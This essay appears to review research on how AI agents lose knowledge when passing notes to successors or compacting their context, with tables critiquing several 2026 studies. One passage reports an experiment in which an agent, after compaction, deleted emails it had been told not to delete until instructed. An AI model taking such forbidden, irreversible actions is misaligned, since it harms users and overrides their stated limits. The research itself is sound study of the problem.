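The record contains the screens and actions of a life but not the agent's reasoning. All four sequences use the same versions of a world in the same order. Their scores are averages over lives five to eight, when the agents have had time to learn.

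The handoff loss is M − R. It splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

M − F measures the loss from changing the agent, since both agents have all the screens and actions but only the agent in M took those actions itself. F − C measures the loss from compressing the record once, when the writer of the note can read the whole record. C − R measures the loss from compressing it repeatedly, when each writer has only the previous note and the record of a single life.

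The parts always add up to the total because F and C cancel out, but how we can interpret each part depends on whether the experiment changes only one thing at a time. Whether it does is least clear for C − R, because a writer with the full record avoids relying on an old summary but also reads more text and has more chance to work out the rules while writing.

### What six models lost

The table gives the average scores and the handoff loss. The share is the loss divided by what the single agent gained from its history, (M − R)/(M − S). The last column gives the life in which the single agent first matched the chain's score in its eighth life. The results for deepseek-v4.1-flash cover 31 worlds, and the others cover all 56.

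| Model | No note | Relay | One agent | Designer's note | Loss | Share | Matching life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 | 19% | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 | 26% | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 | 40% | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 | 48% | 2.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 | 30% | 3.9 |
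| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 | 39% | 3.0 |

Notes helped every model, but less than keeping the full history did. For gpt-6.1-sol, notes raised the score by 1.81 marks and the full history raised it by 2.45, so the chain of notes lost 0.64 marks, or 26% of the gain from the full history.

For four of the six models, the chain scored about as well in its eighth life as the single agent did in its fourth, so seven earlier lives passed on through notes helped about as much as three that the agent remembered.

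The chain reached the goal less often than the single agent for all six models (7% against 15% for gpt-5.6-luna), so Yibo Liu goes too far in arguing that a benchmark that counted only completed worlds would have missed the loss in the weaker models. The marks are still a more sensitive measure, since most of the weaker models' lives end before the goal.

The loss also depends on how hard a world is for the model. The chain lost only 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds that the single gpt-6.1-sol agent solved within two lives. It lost 0.62 on the 20 worlds that the single agent solved in its third or fourth life, and 1.01 on the 23 that it solved later or never. When one life is enough to work out the rules, the note only has to pass them on. The same runs were used to group the worlds and to measure the loss, but luck would weaken this pattern, because a lucky single agent would solve a world early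 and increase the measured loss there.

The loss does not keep growing with difficulty, because an agent that learns nothing from its history has nothing to pass on. For gpt-6-astra, the three losses were 0.09, 0.65 and 0.56. On the worlds built around machines, gpt-6.1-sol lost 2.23 marks, but the four weaker models lost only 0.2 to 0.7 because even their single agents rarely made much progress. As with headroom in team comparisons, a set of worlds that is suitable for measuring the loss in one model may not be suitable for another.

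### Does writing from the record recover the loss?

Yibo Liu ran all four sequences with three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where its handoff loss was largest. The table breaks down the loss in marks.

| Model | Total loss | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Repeated compression as a share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
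| gpt-6.1-sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

Changing the agent did not clearly hurt any model's performance, and gpt-6-astra did slightly better with fresh agents. One possible reason is that the record omits the earlier agents' reasoning, including their wrong guesses, while the single agent keeps its own.

The abstract reports that writing each note from the record recovers 70% to 82% of the loss. That range leaves out gpt-5.6-terra, which recovered 40%. The 82% for gpt-6-astra is also partly due to its fresh agents' advantage, which makes its total loss smaller than its loss from compression. This model lost 1.80 marks to the two kinds of compression together, and repeated compression accounts for 60% of that.

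These percentages also come from the worlds where there was most to recover. Over all 56 worlds, writing from the record raised gpt-6.1-sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.64) of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%. If the overall averages include the same runs on the ten worst worlds, those ten produced about five-sixths of the gain. On the other 46 worlds, the chain lost only about 0.22 marks, and writing from the record recovered about 0.08 of them. For gpt-6-astra, writing from the record recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost on the 29 worlds tested.

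Selecting worlds by their measured loss can exaggerate that loss, but luck seems to explain little of it for gpt-6.1-sol. In new runs on the same ten worlds, chains with the same limit but different instructions for the writer scored 1.57 and 1.98, close to the original 1.65. One instruction asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, and the other asked the writer to revise the inherited note. Both scores were well below the 3.47 that gpt-6.1-sol scored with notes written from the record.

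Longer notes helped. The ordinary relay scored 1.65 with 300 characters, 2.48 with 600, 3.83 with 1,500 and 3.65 with 3,000. Yibo Liu concludes that the character limit isn't what holds the notes back, since a writer with the full record did much better within 300 characters. But the ordinary relay with 1,500 characters did better than that writer. 300 characters seem to be enough for the finished rules, but not for the unexplained observations a later agent would need to work out those rules.

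The same comparison was about even for the other two models, so a developer might prefer longer notes to rereading the record. If each writer rereads every life so far, eight writers read 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 lives in total, compared with 8 if each reads only its own. Rereading also requires the whole record to fit in one context, which it does in these worlds but may not on a task long enough to need handoffs.

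The study has one author, Yibo Liu. Its code is not public, so other researchers would have to rebuild the worlds to check the results. The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size would occur in real work.

### Grading the notes fact by fact

The evaluator knows the rules, so they can check what a note contains as well as how well it works. In Yibo Liu's procedure, a model reads only the note and answers a multiple-choice question about each fact. One option is that the note doesn't give the answer, so each fact counts as right, wrong or absent. Two reader models agreed on 91.1% of 1,591 judgements.

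gpt-6.1-sol's notes had 30% of the facts correct after the first life and 50% from the fifth life on. From one note to the next, a correct fact stayed correct 89% of the time, and a missing fact was correctly added 14% of the time. If these rates stay constant and we ignore the few wrong facts, gains and losses balance when 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11) = 56% of the facts are correct, close to the 50% where the notes stopped improving.

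Yibo Liu describes a chain as good at passing on a conclusion but poor at reaching one. But even at 89% retention per handoff, only 44% of facts would survive seven handoffs unless later agents rediscovered them. Some of the apparent losses may be grading errors, since the two readers disagreed on about 9% of judgements.

The evidence that writers hadn't worked out the missing facts is indirect, because a writer can know a fact and leave it out. On 12 worlds that included the ten worst, late notes by gpt-6.1-sol had 24% of the facts right in the ordinary relay and 47% when the writer could read the record, under the same length limit. On the ten worst worlds, 65% of the claims in its ordinary notes described events in a single life, and only 16% were rules that hold in every version. The writers therefore had space for more rules but used it for other material.

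A more direct test would be to ask the writer the same multiple-choice questions before it writes its note, while it still has access to everything it has seen. If it answers correctly but leaves the fact out of the note, the failure is in the writing. If it can't answer, it hadn't worked the fact out.

Made-up names matter for this kind of grading because a model may already know real facts. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) compressed 2,000 pharmacology facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000 and then asked Claude about 20 of them. It got 40% right and said the other 60% were missing. But at the original length of about 55 characters per fact, the summary had room for only about 55 facts, or 3% of the total. Unless the summary captured general patterns, some of the correct answers probably came from Claude's training or from an unusually lucky choice of questions.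 Asking the same questions without the summary would show how much Claude already knew.

### Chains of people

Yibo Liu's design follows a human experiment by Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. Ten chains of eight players each tried ten unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game and then left a message for the next player, who could edit it and pass it on. The first players completed almost 20 levels in total, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more levels than the one before.

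In most games, the chains reached the same highest level as individuals who played alone with unlimited lives, and took roughly the same number of lives to do so. Tessler and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.87 between the learning curves of chains and individuals across games. This shows that the same games were hard for both, but not that both learned equally fast, because the correlation could have been just as high if chains had needed twice as many lives in every game.

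The control group was not closely matched to the chains. It came from an earlier study that used a different recruitment site, and its players might have taken more risks because they had unlimited lives. Control players also resumed at the level they had reached, while each new member of a chain started from the first level, which put the chains at a disadvantage.

The language models' chains learned about half as fast as a single agent, but this doesn't show that people write better notes. Successive human players played the same levels, so a message could include advice about a particular level. They also had two lives to understand a game before writing. They could edit the message they inherited, but this probably isn't the main difference, since asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note raised its score only from 1.65 to 1.98. People can play a graphical version of the artificial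 worlds, so a direct comparison is possible.

### When an agent summarises its own work

An agent working alone may also have to rely on notes. In context compaction, the software replaces the agent's history with a summary when its context fills up, and the agent continues from the summary. Tirmazi, Markelon and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Compaction Theory* that compaction happens many times in a session, and that working from the full history would mean compacting all of it again for every query. Later summaries are therefore often based on earlier ones, as in the ordinary relay.

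Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what repeated summaries leave out. In one of their benchmarks, agents rebuild a program that they can run but not read, under three rules against cheating. Of these three rules, the first summary left out an average of 0.92, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

Part of this rise may reflect which runs last that long. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the models that lose more rules also compact more often, the average will rise even if no individual run loses more rules. An evaluator could rule this out by following the same runs from their first summary to their last.

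Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had about the same task scores however often they compacted their context, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower on one benchmark when it compacted more often. Salle and colleagues explain that the agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the context. An evaluator who looked only at the task score would miss that the agents had lost their rules.

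Salle and colleagues found no gain from saving the full history to a file before each compaction. This seems to conflict with Yibo Liu's results, but in his experiment the writer of the note had the record in its context. Salle and colleagues only told the agent where the file was, and it still wrote its summary from the current context. The difference might also come from the tasks, since their agents already had their own files to consult.

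When a summary omits a rule, the agent may take actions the rule forbids. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction and a message to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75.

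Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction was probably not the only cause. None of the three conditions sent the agent the same message to continue while leaving its history intact, so the experiment can't show how many deletions the message itself would have caused.

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 such instructions into long transcripts and found that summaries kept 17% of them on average. This average depends heavily on which methods and transcripts are included. Two simple methods that don't use a language model to write a summary kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 6.7% to 98%.

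They then tested whether a model followed the instructions by having it choose between two options. On one set of transcripts, the model chose the compliant option 54.4% of the time, although only 11.6% of the summaries contained the instruction. With two options, even guessing would give about 50%. They correct for this with a ratio:

(compliance after compaction − compliance without the instruction) / (compliance with the instruction added after compaction − compliance without it).

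The ratio is 0 if compaction removes all of the instruction's effect and 1 if it removes none. Keeping the instructions in a separate list, which a small model compiled from the user's messages, raised compliance on these transcripts to 96.2%.

Other studies measure whether an agent can still finish its task. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and replaces the agent's history partway through with a summary about a tenth as long. Across the 12 models that wrote summaries, the agent solved an average of 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries from the best model, it solved 68.5%.

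The drop from 100% overstates the effect of compaction. A task that the agent solves 80% of the time would pass the selection 51% of the time, so some new runs would fail even without compaction. The agent was also limited to the number of actions that the original successful run took after that point. To isolate the loss from compaction, the evaluator needs new runs that continue with the full history and the same action limit.

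Chen and colleagues did include runs without a summary on the programming tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved, grouped by how much of the original run came before the cut.

| Point of the cut | Original files, no summary | Edited files, no summary | Edited files and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

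The summary added nothing at the earliest cut and about 14 points at the later ones. At the latest cut, the edited files alone raised the share of tasks solved by 56 points. On web searches, where the findings were only in the context, the share solved with a summary fell from 52.9% at the earliest cut to 34.6% at the latest. So the same summarising methods can seem to get better or worse as a task goes on, depending on where the agent's progress is stored.

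An agent may also finish its task but do more work to recover what the summary left out. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Shuyu Liu (2026) cut agents' context to a fifth of its length on planning tasks and counted their tool calls. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of tasks with the full context and 85% with the shortened one, a difference within the noise, but its calls to look up information rose from 21.0 to 63.9. In another environment, where agents could observe the missing information directly, the same shortening caused no such increase.
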